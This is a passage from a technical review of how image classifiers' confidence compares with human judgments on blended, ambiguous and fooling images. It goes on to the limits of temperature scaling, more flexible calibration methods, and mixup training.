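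A second series, between an elephant and a rabbit and judged by twenty other people, gave weaker support. Most classifiers again leaned towards rabbit, though less strongly, while AlexNet leaned towards elephant at every guidance scale. All eight classifiers switched more sharply than people at guidance scales of 7.5 and 10, but four switched less sharply at 12.5 and five did at 15. People were also more biased than most classifiers at 2.5, where their boundary of 0.526 was farther from the midpoint than that of any classifier except AlexNet.

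A boundary at 0.5 isn't necessarily the right one, because 0.5 is the midpoint between two lists of numbers in CLIP, and the picture made from it may not look half duck and half rabbit. The better-supported result is that people and classifiers placed their boundaries differently on the same duck-rabbit images. Hu and colleagues leave open whether this difference comes from the classifiers' training or some peculiarity of generated images. The type of network mattered little, and even CORnet-S, whose design imitates the brain's visual system, was no closer to people than the others.

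### What the forced choice leaves out

People chose between two buttons, while each classifier assigned probabilities to a thousand classes. To make the answers comparable, the researchers averaged each classifier's probabilities over three rabbit classes and over two duck classes, then rescaled the two averages to sum to one. They used these as the probabilities for randomly drawing a "duck" or "rabbit" answer, and repeated the draw to simulate 19 participants per classifier.

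Rescaling gives the classifier the same hint that people had, but it discards the probability assigned to other classes. Suppose a classifier gives three rabbit classes 0.27 each and two duck classes 0.09 each. Together these classes hold 99% of the probability, and the rescaled value for rabbit is 0.27 ÷ 0.36, or 0.75. If all five probabilities were a hundred times smaller, about 99% of the probability would be on other classes, but the rescaled value would still be 0.75. The experiment therefore cannot show how confident the classifiers were that an image contained either animal.

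The choice of classes could also affect the measured bias. The averaging favours ducks, because a classifier that spread 0.5 over the three rabbit classes and 0.5 over the two duck classes would count as only 40% rabbit. But the two duck classes are "drake" and "red-breasted merganser", so a classifier may assign much of the probability for a duck-like picture to a class such as "goose", which the comparison leaves out.

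The classifiers had no general difficulty with generated animals. On 120 images made from "a duck" or "a rabbit" alone, seven classifiers chose the right animal every time, and AlexNet made one mistake. These answers also came from rescaled probabilities.

Each point on a curve averages ten different images. If half the answers are "rabbit" when α is 0.45, all ten images may be ambiguous, or five may be clear ducks and five clear rabbits. A steep curve therefore does not show that a classifier was overconfident about any particular image, nor does a shallow one show that people were unsure.

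### Digits on the classifiers' boundaries

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people find images on classifiers' decision boundaries ambiguous. They trained five small classifiers and a diffusion model on MNIST digits. At each denoising step, they adjusted the image to bring the classifiers' outputs closer to a chosen target.

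Half the images had to leave one classifier undecided between two digits, such as 3 and 7, with a probability above 0.4 for each. The other half had to make two classifiers disagree, for example with one answering "3" and the other "7", each with confidence above 0.9. At least one of the two must be badly overconfident about such an image, although all five classifiers were right on more than 92% of ordinary digits.

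Images on a boundary can look like meaningless smudges. To avoid this, the team asked participants whether generated images were digits, trained a network to predict their answers, and used it to guide image generation and filter the results. They then asked 400 other people to name the digits and excluded 154 who failed too many easy test items. The remaining 246 gave 116,715 answers for 19,943 images, which form the variMNIST dataset.

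For nearly 80% of the images, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits. But people often agreed on which one. For about half of the images, the entropy of their answers was close to zero, the value it takes when everyone agrees. The team counted an image as a success if the two digits together got at least 80% of the answers and each got at least 10%. With about six answers per image, five votes for "3" and one for "7" were enough, so a single careless click could produce a success.

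The success rate was above 35% for 1 and 7 and for 4 and 9, which have similar shapes, but below 3% for 1 and 8. The classifiers have boundaries between all pairs of digits, including pairs that people seldom confuse. Steering a diffusion model towards two similar digits might also produce ambiguous images without using a classifier's boundary, so the successes are only partial evidence that people and classifiers share boundaries.

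The team also compared the entropy of each classifier's output with the entropy of people's answers. For the VGG network, the rank correlation was 0.08 (1 would mean that both ranked the images in the same order of uncertainty, and 0 that the rankings were unrelated), so its uncertainty was almost no guide to people's. The image selection may have lowered this correlation, since half the images were included only if two classifiers gave confident but different answers.

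The correlation rose to 0.74 after the team fine-tuned the network (trained it further) on a mixture of ordinary digits and variMNIST images paired with people's answers. They held back a fifth of the data for testing. The result shows that a small network can learn to predict much of people's disagreement from the images. It does not show that the original network had the same boundaries as people, because the improvement came from training on people's answers.

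People also judge the same image differently. Fine-tuning a separate network on each participant's answers improved the prediction of that person's choices by about 5 percentage points on average, and helped for 241 of the 246 participants. In a follow-up with 18 people, Wei and colleagues used such networks to make images meant to make one person answer "3" and another "7". When two people split between the intended digits, each chose the one meant for them about 12 percentage points more often than with the original images.

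In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to faces whose expressions were hard for a classifier to identify. Sixty-six people gave 22,450 answers to 1,678 images, and for nearly 80% of the images they again gave mostly the intended answers. Fine-tuning on people's answers again improved predictions, so the approach isn't limited to digits.

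### Votes on ordinary photographs

People also disagree about photographs that nobody designed to be ambiguous. Researchers usually measure this disagreement with CIFAR-10H, the votes that Peterson and colleagues collected on the CIFAR-10 test images. Each of 2,571 people labelled 200 images. Standard networks did not reproduce the pattern of the votes, even when their top answer matched people's.

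The team then trained eight types of network on the vote shares instead of one-hot labels. These networks were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. Their accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less familiar pictures, such as zebras that counted as horses. Networks trained on labels softened in other ways matched people's uncertainty less well, which suggests that how people split their votes mattered as well as the softness of the labels. The main obstacle to this method is the cost of collecting so many votes.

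Disagreement among people predicts a network's mistakes better than the network's confidence predicts people's mistakes. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) compared three sets of human labels for CIFAR-10 images with the answers of 13 networks. The networks tended to make the same mistakes as one another, and different ones from people. When the team grouped images by the networks' confidence, the networks' accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point for each additional point of confidence, but people's accuracy rose by only 0.11. People were less accurate than the networks overall, but more accurate on the images where the networks were least confident. By contrast, both people and networks were less accurate on images that the CIFAR-10H voters had disagreed about.

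The link between network confidence and human accuracy may be weak partly because some people labeled carelessly. The human labels were only about 82% accurate, and people who click without looking make mistakes on easy and hard pictures alike.

### Can people decipher fooling images?

An ambiguous image gives people some reason for each answer. Fooling images seem meaningless to people, yet classifiers label them with great confidence. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, questioned whether people find such images meaningless. They told participants that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess the name.

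In the first experiment, people saw 48 of the patterned images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. They chose between AlexNet's label and a random one from the same set, and picked AlexNet's 74% of the time. In another experiment they chose from all 48 labels, and 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. The figure was 90% when participants were asked what the picture showed, with no mention of a machine.

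Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that these percentages count people and not answers. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses at random should match the network once on average, so two matches were enough to count as above chance. By the same method, which also counted half of those with exactly one match, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have agreed with the network. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on even half of the images. The average agreement in the experiments on fooling images was:

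| Task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns: network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns: network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns: 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns: 48 labels, name the picture | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static: find the image that matches a label | 29.0% | 12.5% |

Nearly all participants agreed with the network somewhat more often than if they had guessed, but still disagreed with it on most images when choosing among 48 labels. A few images accounted for much of the agreement, including one labelled "chainlink fence" that looked like a fence. In one experiment, agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images.

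How often people agreed with the network also depended heavily on which labels they were offered. In a new experiment, people chose among four labels for each of ten images. When the three wrong labels were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared obvious features with the image, agreement fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected by chance. For an orange curve that the network called "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People could apparently narrow the answer down to things that are orange and glow, but not to a volcano. The network chose "volcano" with more than 99% confidence, although it could also have chosen any of the other three labels.

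Dujmović and colleagues then tried images on which at least nine of ten networks agreed. When people were offered tempting alternative labels, they agreed with the networks less often than chance. This was partly a result of the design, because the team used other people's descriptions of the images to choose the alternatives. Their test with static avoided this problem. They made new images to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18, then showed people three of them alongside real photographs of an object and asked which of the three contained that object. People did no better than chance.

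Zhou and Firestone had already conceded that people probably don't recognize most of these images in the ordinary sense. A person can see that a cloud looks like a dog without mistaking it for one, but a classifier's output can't capture that difference. On this view, "bagel" may be a reasonable label for a golden ring when a classifier has to pick one from its list.

That supports the label but not the 99% confidence. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers had earlier asked 200 people to choose one of ten labels for each fooling image and rate their confidence from 0 to 100% (*Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, 2019). The ratings were far below the networks' 99.6% for patterns, static and fake digits alike. Zhou and Firestone suggest that a group's answers might also show "high confidence" if one applied softmax to the votes. But the result would depend on how the votes were scaled. If one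 label had 55% of the votes and another 45%, multiplying the vote shares by 50 before the softmax would give the first label a probability of 0.993, even if every voter had been guessing.

### Do people and networks make the same mistakes?

Agreement on labels can be high simply because both observers are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore measure error consistency, which is based on whether two observers are right and wrong on the same images. It uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

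kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Here "agreement" means that two observers are both right or both wrong about an image. Suppose each makes ten mistakes on 100 images. If their mistakes are unrelated, they should both be right on 81 images and both be wrong on one, so the expected agreement is 0.82. Kappa is 0 if they share only one mistake, 0.44 if they share five, and 1 if they share all ten.

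Earlier experiments found that people are more consistent with one another than with networks. One possible explanation is that networks resemble the first fast pass of human vision, and the differences arise later, when memory and feedback within the brain affect the answer. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, 2026) tested this by limiting how long people could view the images. If the explanation is right, error consistency between people and networks should peak at short viewing times.

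Participants saw each image for between 8.3 and 267 milliseconds, followed by a noisy pattern to interrupt further processing. They then had 800 milliseconds to tap one of eight categories on a touchscreen. Ten networks classified the same images. The comparison used noisy and blurred versions because modern networks make almost no mistakes on clear photographs of these categories.

People were right 40% of the time after 17 milliseconds, when guessing would give 12.5%. Their error consistency with the networks was near zero at 8.3 milliseconds, when they could barely see the images. It rose with viewing time and never exceeded the roughly 0.4 found in earlier work, so there was no early peak. From 17 milliseconds onwards, people were more consistent with one another than with the networks. Neither the size of a network nor the way it was trained reliably predicted how closely its errors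 matched people's.

Kappa depends on accuracy, which weakens the evidence from the shortest viewing times. If a person is right on 40% of the images and a network on 85%, they must differ on at least 45%, so kappa cannot exceed 0.21. The lack of a peak at 17 milliseconds could be partly due to people's low accuracy. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) also attributes some of the low consistency in earlier work to differences in accuracy. But accuracy can't easily explain the low values at the longest viewing time. People were then right on about 90% of the noisy images, so kappa with a network at 85% could reach 0.77.

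Klein and colleagues cannot rule out all feedback in the brain, since they estimate that it had up to 200 milliseconds to influence the answers. They also removed ambiguous photographs. Their measure, error consistency, requires a correct answer for every image, so it cannot be applied to a duck-rabbit or a fooling image. They expect people and networks to differ even more on pictures without a correct label, such as inkblots, but testing this would require a different measure.

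## Correcting confidence after training, and where that fails

Retraining a network takes a lot of computation, so the most common way to correct its confidence without retraining is to change only how its logits become probabilities. The standard method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues found very effective on the networks of 2017. It has only one adjustable number, so it is easy to work out what it can do for a blended or unfamiliar image.

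### One number for every picture

Temperature scaling divides each logit z by the same number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

probability of class k = e^(z_k ÷ T) ÷ (sum of e^(z_j ÷ T) over all classes j)

A temperature above 1 shrinks every margin and lowers the confidence, and a temperature below 1 does the reverse. Fitting T means finding the value that minimizes the average cross-entropy loss on labelled photographs that the network did not train on, while keeping the network's weights fixed.

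Suppose a two-class classifier has a margin of 10 on every held-out photograph, which means a confidence of 0.99995, but gets only 98.2% of them right. The loss is lowest when the confidence equals the accuracy. A confidence of 0.982 corresponds to a margin of 4, so the fitted temperature is 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5. The table shows its effect on three pictures, along with that of a higher temperature:

| Picture | Margin | Confidence at T = 1 | At T = 2.5 | At T = 4.7 |
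|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 70/30 blend | 4 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Strange image | 40 | almost 1 | 0.9999999 | 0.9998 |

The fitted temperature gives the clean photograph the right confidence. It also lowers the blend's confidence to 0.83, which is still too high if the mixing ratio is the correct target. A temperature of 4.7 would give the blend exactly 0.70, but clean photographs would get only 0.89, although the classifier is right on 98% of them. The strange image's confidence stays near 1 at both temperatures because its margin is so large.

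Dividing the logits by T does not change the order of the classes, so the top answer and the accuracy stay the same. With two classes, it doesn't change the order of the images by confidence either. The strange image therefore has the highest confidence at every temperature, and no threshold can reject it and still accept the clean photograph. With more classes, the order of two images can change, because their confidence also depends on the lower logits.

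Adjusting a single number, the temperature, can still improve calibration a lot on ordinary photographs. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that much of a network's calibration error is usually general overconfidence or underconfidence, which this adjustment can correct.

### Confidence around the training images

Temperature scaling can also fail on ordinary photographs if classes overlap, so that the same picture could belong to either of two classes. Chidambaram and Ge base their argument for this on the regions described earlier, where confidence stays near 1 for the first 20% to 30% of the distance from a training image to the nearest image of another class.

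They drew 500 random points at each of several fractions of that distance, up to one half. Using fractions makes the images comparable, because some lie much closer to another class than others do. Within the regions, the results hardly varied between images and were similar for all five types of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers.

The regions appeared once a network had reached zero training error. On CIFAR-10, three of the five networks already showed similar behaviour after 50 passes through the data, and the results after 250 passes were nearly the same as after 500. Networks trained on the full image sets largely showed the same pattern. The pattern was less uniform around test images because the networks misclassified some of them.

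These regions are large compared with the changes that an attacker needs. The smallest distance between training images of different classes was about 10, and Chidambaram and Ge cite earlier work in which a carefully chosen change of about 0.1 altered a network's answer. But moving an image by 3, or 30% of 10, in a random direction changes each of its 3,072 numbers by only about 0.05 standard deviations. A person would see the same photograph with faint noise, so it is reasonable for the confidence to stay the same. The problem is that the confidence was already almost 1, even if the photograph could have belonged to another class.

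### Why even the best temperature can fail

Chidambaram and Ge begin their proof with "pictures" made of a single number. The classes come in pairs, such as cat and dog, and each class covers an interval, half of which overlaps its partner's. A number in the overlap is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, so the correct probability there is 0.5 for each.

Suppose there are 100 classes and one training example in the shared half is labeled "cat". The network gives it a logit of 10 for cat and 0 for each of the other 99 classes, and gives nearly the same logits to new examples close by. The table shows how different temperatures affect the predictions for those new examples. Its last column uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages ln(true probability ÷ predicted probability), weighted by the true probabilities. It is zero only if every predicted probability is correct.

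| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Each other class | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.996 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 4.3 |
| 2.18 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 2.3 |
| Extremely high | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.9 |

The dog logit is no higher than the truck or frog logit, so any temperature that raises the probability of "dog" raises the probabilities of the 98 irrelevant classes just as much. The probability of "dog" can never exceed 0.01, although the correct value is 0.5.

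The theorem extends this to pictures with any number of dimensions. Under the theorem, even with an ideal temperature, chosen with knowledge of the true probabilities, the KL divergence still grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of classes. The error of an even guess over all classes grows at the same rate, so Chidambaram and Ge call such a network asymptotically no better than random. In the example, the best temperature beats an even guess by a factor of 2.3 to 3.9, but this factor doesn't keep improving as the number of classes increases.

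The proof assumes that the classes are about equally common, that many of them overlap with a few others, and that the pictures are spread fairly evenly within each overlap. It also assumes that, for each training picture, the network's correct logit exceeds every other logit by more than ln k, where k is the number of classes, and that the incorrect logits stay within a fixed distance of one another. The correct logit must also change little in a small neighbourhood around many of the training pictures in the overlaps.

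The experiment supports the assumption about neighbourhoods only indirectly, because it sampled random directions. The theorem concerns new pictures from the same source as the training data, which may lie in quite different directions. The assumption about incorrect logits may also be too pessimistic for a realistic number of classes. If the network gave the cat in the example a dog logit of 8 instead of 0, a temperature of 2 would produce 0.49 for cat and 0.18 for dog.

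The theorem also covers the whole list of probabilities, whereas the expected calibration error (ECE) uses only the top one. At a temperature of 2.18, "cat" gets 0.50 and is right half the time, so the top confidence is calibrated in the overlap even though the probability for "dog" is 100 times too low. The failure therefore matters most to someone who needs to know the second possibility. The same temperature would also give "cat" 0.50 for similar logits outside the overlap, where the answer is certain.

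### Why blends can help

Chidambaram and Ge's second theorem shows that a different training loss can avoid this failure. Mixup trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same ratio. In the single-number example, many different pairs of training examples blend to the same point in the overlap, some with more cat and some with more dog. The output that minimizes the mixup loss at that point is a weighted average of all the blended labels, so both classes get a substantial probability. The KL divergence then stays below a constant, however many classes there are. That constant need not be small, so the theorem does not guarantee good calibration.

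Blends of two photographs lie on straight lines, which have no volume in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. The general proof therefore uses a loss that blends one more picture than there are dimensions, or 3,073 pictures for CIFAR-10. Chidambaram and Ge acknowledge that this is unrealistic and conjecture that two pictures are enough for real networks. In their experiment, ordinary mixup, which blends two pictures, removed the regions of near-constant confidence. The proof also assumes that classes that don't overlap are far apart, that blends cover nearly everywhere real pictures occur, and that the network is not too certain anywhere else.

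### The revised version and its tests

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, revised the first theorem to include the amount of overlap. The lower bound on the error is now proportional to

(1 − α − 1/k) × ln k

where α is 0 if paired classes overlap completely and 1 if they don't overlap at all. With 100 classes, increasing α from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the bound by about four fifths. The revised version also replaces the measurements of confidence around training images with a check that margins barely change within a distance of 10. The average top logit on CIFAR-10 training images was 14.6 and the second-highest was 0.4. On CIFAR-100 they were 18.6 and 5.5, which leaves more room for a similar class to stand out from the rest.

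The new tests started with artificial data, in which each example was a list of 300 random numbers from one of two classes. Moving the averages of the two classes closer together increased the overlap. The first column below gives the accuracy of the best possible classifier, calculated from the distance between the averages, and the other columns give the loss on test data followed by the ECE:

| Best possible accuracy | Standard training and temperature scaling | Mixup | Blends of five examples |
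|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.26; 0.04 | 0.19; 0.12 | 0.27; 0.20 |
| 67% | 3.73; 0.40 | 0.75; 0.15 | 0.68; 0.05 |
| 53% | 4.30; 0.47 | 0.82; 0.19 | 0.74; 0.10 |

Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE when the classes hardly overlapped, but by far the highest when they overlapped more. The team then created overlaps in real image sets by pairing the classes and switching some training labels within each pair. On CIFAR-10, the loss after temperature scaling rose from 2.01 with the original labels to 5.95 when they switched half of them. With mixup, it rose from 0.82 to 1.77. Mixup networks were also more accurate on CIFAR-10, which explains part of the difference. On house numbers, they were less accurate but still had a much lower loss.

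Some of these losses are higher than they should be with a well-chosen temperature. An extremely high temperature gives every class the same probability, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, with two classes and ln 10, or 2.30, with ten, whatever the correct labels are. The best temperature can't give a higher loss than that, yet the reported losses reach 4.30 and 5.95. Temperature scaling also lowered the loss by about 9% in every test on real images, regardless of how many labels were wrong. A temperature of roughly 1.1 would have that effect, so the fitting procedure may have stopped too early.

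Chidambaram and Ge give a different explanation for the small benefit. They trained their models without the usual measures against overfitting, such as weight decay, whereas earlier studies that found larger benefits had used them. Whichever explanation is right, the tests probably make temperature scaling look worse than it is. This doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes an ideal temperature.

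### More flexible corrections

Other methods replace the single number with a more flexible function of the logits. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, compared their own method with 20 existing ones, including temperature scaling. They used 15 trained classifiers and six image collections, with between 10 and 1,000 classes. The table shows how much of the original ECE remained on average for some of the methods:

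| Correction | Share of the original ECE left |
|---|---|
| Matrix scaling | 57% |
| Vector scaling | 49% |
| Temperature scaling | 39% |
| Spline calibration | 27% |
| Gaussian process calibration | 24% |
| h-calibration | 21% |

Vector scaling and matrix scaling are more flexible than a single temperature but did worse. Vector scaling adjusts each class separately, and matrix scaling can also combine the logits of different classes. h-calibration had the lowest average error on all 17 calibration measures that Huang and colleagues used. Its advantage was larger on measures that cover every class's probability, not just the top one.

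The method is named after a strict form of calibration. A classifier is h-calibrated if every probability it gives for any picture is within h of the true probability. Ordinary calibration allows errors on different pictures to cancel. The earlier classifier, which had a confidence of 0.8 on both sharp and blurred photographs, had an ECE of zero even though it was off by 0.2 on each group. It therefore could not be h-calibrated for any h below 0.2.

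True probabilities are unknown, so the method works with groups. It sorts the predicted probabilities for all pictures and classes, then moves a window of 200 predictions along the list. In each window, it compares the average probability with the share of predictions that came true. It then adjusts a function of the logits to reduce these gaps, keeping the order of the classes so that accuracy stays the same. Huang and colleagues argue that this works better than cross-entropy, which compares each probability with a single label. One label can't reveal the true probability, just as one coin toss can't reveal a coin's bias, but a window of similar predictions acts like a set of repeated labels.

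However, the method does not fully enforce its own definition. The proof by Huang and colleagues requires checking every possible group of predictions with similar probabilities, but their algorithm checks only whole windows. The sharp and blurred photographs would fall into the same windows, so their errors would still cancel. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no method can strictly guarantee the limit h when each picture has only one label and nothing else is known about the true probabilities.

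Like temperature scaling, such corrections are limited because they use only the logits. If a blend and a hard photograph have the same logits, they get the same probabilities. With two classes, if a strange image has a larger margin than a clean photograph, any function that preserves the order of the margins leaves the strange image with at least as much confidence.

### When the pictures change

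The 15 classifiers in that comparison were tested on pictures from the same collections as the fitting data. A correction can fail when the pictures change, because accuracy may drop much faster than the margins do. Suppose blur reduces the margin in the two-class example from 10 to 8 and the accuracy from 98.2% to 80%. The fitted temperature of 2.5 then gives a confidence of 0.96, which is 0.16 too high. The blurred pictures would need a temperature of about 5.8, but fitting it requires labelled examples of blurred pictures.

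According to Minderer and colleagues, Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that both accuracy and calibration get worse as data become less like the training data. Methods that improved calibration on ordinary data did not necessarily improve it on changed data.

Minderer and colleagues measured 180 networks from 16 families. They fitted each network's temperature on a fifth of the ImageNet validation photographs, then tested the networks on the rest and on several sets of images that differed from them. One set contained photographs with blur, pixelation and other distortions at five strengths, and another contained drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of the objects. Calibration error generally rose with the strength of the distortion, both with and without temperature scaling. It rose more slowly for Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers than for other families. Larger networks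 tended to be slightly worse calibrated on ordinary photographs but better calibrated on strongly distorted ones.

The families that did best on ordinary photographs also tended to do best on changed ones. This need not contradict the 2019 result, because that study compared correction methods, while Minderer and colleagues compared network designs. The amount of training data did not explain the differences between families. After temperature scaling, one network had an ECE of 0.0185 whether its initial training used 1.3 million pictures or 300 million.

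Such comparisons also depend on the number of bins used to compute ECE. Minderer and colleagues showed that changing the number of bins could reverse the apparent relationship between accuracy and calibration, because chance differences between confidence and accuracy in small bins add more to the measured error of less accurate networks.

Small differences in calibration can also matter less than accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared two networks, assuming that a user could reject the least confident answers at a fixed penalty for each. One network had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty as long as the user rejected no more than 70% of the pictures.

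More recent networks do not always become worse calibrated when the pictures change. Hekler and colleagues found three that did not, all of them underconfident on ImageNet. A temperature below 1 would correct their underconfidence on the original photographs but could leave them overconfident on the new ones.

### Uncertainty that disappears during training

One can also try to keep confidence from growing too high during training, rather than correct it afterwards. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked the calibration of several networks throughout training. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the ECE was lowest around pass 60 of 200, then rose while accuracy improved only slightly. The network was less accurate and worse calibrated at pass 40 than at pass 60, so stopping as early as possible would not help.

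At pass 60, the network still had low confidence on pictures near the edges of the class clusters in its features. By pass 200, almost no such low-confidence pictures remained. Xie and colleagues split the pictures by the network's confidence at the early stage and found that its confidence on the uncertain group eventually rose nearly to the level of the certain group. Further training had therefore removed most of the difference in confidence between easier and harder pictures.

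The timing suggests that smaller training steps could be the cause. The schedule cut the step size to a fifth at pass 60, and Yang and colleagues had found that decision boundaries became thinner after each such cut. Smaller steps may let the network fit hard pictures that it had been uncertain about. But the cut doesn't have to be sudden, since a Vision Transformer whose step size shrank gradually showed the same rise in ECE on CIFAR-100.

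Xie and colleagues use the early network as a reference. They save a copy of it and train with two extra penalties. One grows as the new network's probabilities move away from those of the copy. The other uses a second set of target probabilities, based on how close the copy's features for a picture are to the average features of each class. To test whether the timing mattered, they also tried a later, more accurate copy as the reference:

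| Images | ECE, standard training | ECE, late reference | ECE, early reference | Accuracy, standard and early reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 94.6% and 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.092 | 0.062 | 0.013 | 76.8% and 77.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.055 | 0.036 | 0.014 | 64.5% and 65.3% |

The late reference also reduced the error, so part of the benefit probably comes from training on softer labels of any kind. The early reference reduced it much more, which suggests that its uncertainty contains useful information about individual pictures. The comparison covered 11 other calibration methods for image classifiers but not temperature scaling, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a fitted temperature could have achieved without retraining.

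The method also had a lower ECE than most of the alternatives on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 distorted by noise, blur and other changes, at every strength of distortion. It helped much less with unfamiliar objects. For a CIFAR-10 network, it reduced the ECE on familiar photographs by 84%, but a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar photographs still accepted 60% of CIFAR-100 photographs, compared with 61% after standard training.

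## Training on blended images with mixup

Mixup trains a network on blended images whose labels give the share of each class. This changes how the network learns to produce its logits, whereas temperature scaling and similar corrections only transform a trained network's logits. Zhang and colleagues introduced mixup to make networks behave more linearly between training images, and found that it also reduced memorization of wrong labels. Researchers have since disagreed about whether it makes a network's confidence more reliable.

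### The algorithm

Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a random batch of training images and pair each image with another one.
2. Draw a mixing ratio λ between 0 and 1.
3. Average the pixels of the two images with weights λ and 1 − λ, and average their one-hot labels with the same weights.
4. Adjust the network to lower the cross-entropy between its output and the mixed label.

A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog therefore has the label 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. The mixing ratio comes from a Beta distribution whose shape depends on a setting, α. When α is 1, every ratio is equally likely, so one of the two images has a weight above 0.9 in 20% of blends. When α is 0.2, this happens in 67% of blends, so most look almost like ordinary photographs. An α close to zero amounts to ordinary training, while a very large α makes nearly every blend 50/50.

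### The best margin for a blend

Suppose there are only two classes and the network gives the 70/30 blend a probability p of being a cat. The loss is

−0.7 × ln p − 0.3 × ln(1 − p)

Its slope with respect to the margin is p − 0.7, so the loss is lowest when p is 0.7. That corresponds to a margin of ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. The table compares this loss with the loss for a one-hot label:

| Margin | Probability of "cat" | Loss with the label "cat" | Loss with the label 0.7 cat, 0.3 dog |
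|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.727 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 1.218 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 3.000 |

A larger margin always lowers the loss under a one-hot label, but not under a mixed one. For example, the idealized linear classifier gave a 70/30 blend a margin of 4, and under the mixed label that margin has twice the lowest possible loss.

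The best probability always equals the mixing ratio λ, so the best margin is ln(λ ÷ (1 − λ)), which is 0 for a 50/50 blend and 2.2 for a 90/10 blend. A network that learned this perfectly would have confidence above 0.9 on only 20% of the path between two photographs, compared with 78% for the idealized classifier.

The lowest possible loss on a blend of images from two different classes is above zero. With ten equally common classes and an α of 1, the lowest possible average is 0.45. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) notes that a sufficiently flexible network is near its optimum only when its loss approaches such a lower bound. Enlarging every margin, as ordinary training does, eventually raises the loss on the blends.

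A real network may not be able to follow the ideal curve, which can leave it underconfident on ordinary photographs. Suppose the margin can only change linearly as the cat is blended into the dog. With an α of 1, the best line runs from +2.6 to −2.6. The unblended cat then gets a confidence of only 0.93, even if the classifier labels 99% of such cats correctly.

*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) proves that ordinary training and mixup can have different optima, using an example with two inputs, −1 and 1. The label is positive a quarter of the time at −1 and three quarters of the time at 1, and ordinary training of a two-parameter classifier reproduces these frequencies exactly. With mixup, the average label changes linearly between the inputs, but the classifier's probability follows an S-shaped curve. The curve that fits best is slightly flatter than the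 one from ordinary training, so the probabilities at both inputs move slightly towards 0.5.

### When a blend resembles something else

The mixing ratio can also be the wrong label. Suppose 50/50 blends of handwritten 5s and 2s look exactly like an 8, and the training data contain as many of these blends as real 8s. The average label for this picture is then 0.5 for "8" and 0.25 each for "5" and "2". A network that minimizes the loss will give real 8s a confidence of only 0.5.

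Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, call this conflict manifold intrusion. The manifold is the part of image space that real pictures occupy. Their method, AdaMixUp, learns which blends to avoid. According to *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021), it trains two extra networks, one to propose how to mix the images and the other to predict whether a blend would coincide with a third class. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) instead restricts mixing to images close to each other.

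It is unclear how often such conflicts matter. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a dataset on which mixup fails to minimize the ordinary training loss, but proves that mixup does minimize it under fairly mild conditions. Exact collisions are probably rarer for photographs than for digits, because a blend of two photographs usually looks like a double exposure. Averaging conflicting labels can also be useful, as in Chidambaram and Ge's theorem on overlapping classes.

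Another option is to change the labels to match what people see, but in Collins and colleagues' experiments, replacing the mixing ratio with people's estimates of it did not help.

### Calibration on ordinary photographs

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) were the first to study mixup's effect on calibration, in *On Mixup Training*. They trained several types of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, STL-10 (photographs in ten classes) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They compared mixup with ordinary training and with label smoothing, which moves a small part of each one-hot label to the other classes without blending images. Mixup generally had the lowest calibration error of the three.

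The results for ResNet-18 show how much depends on α:

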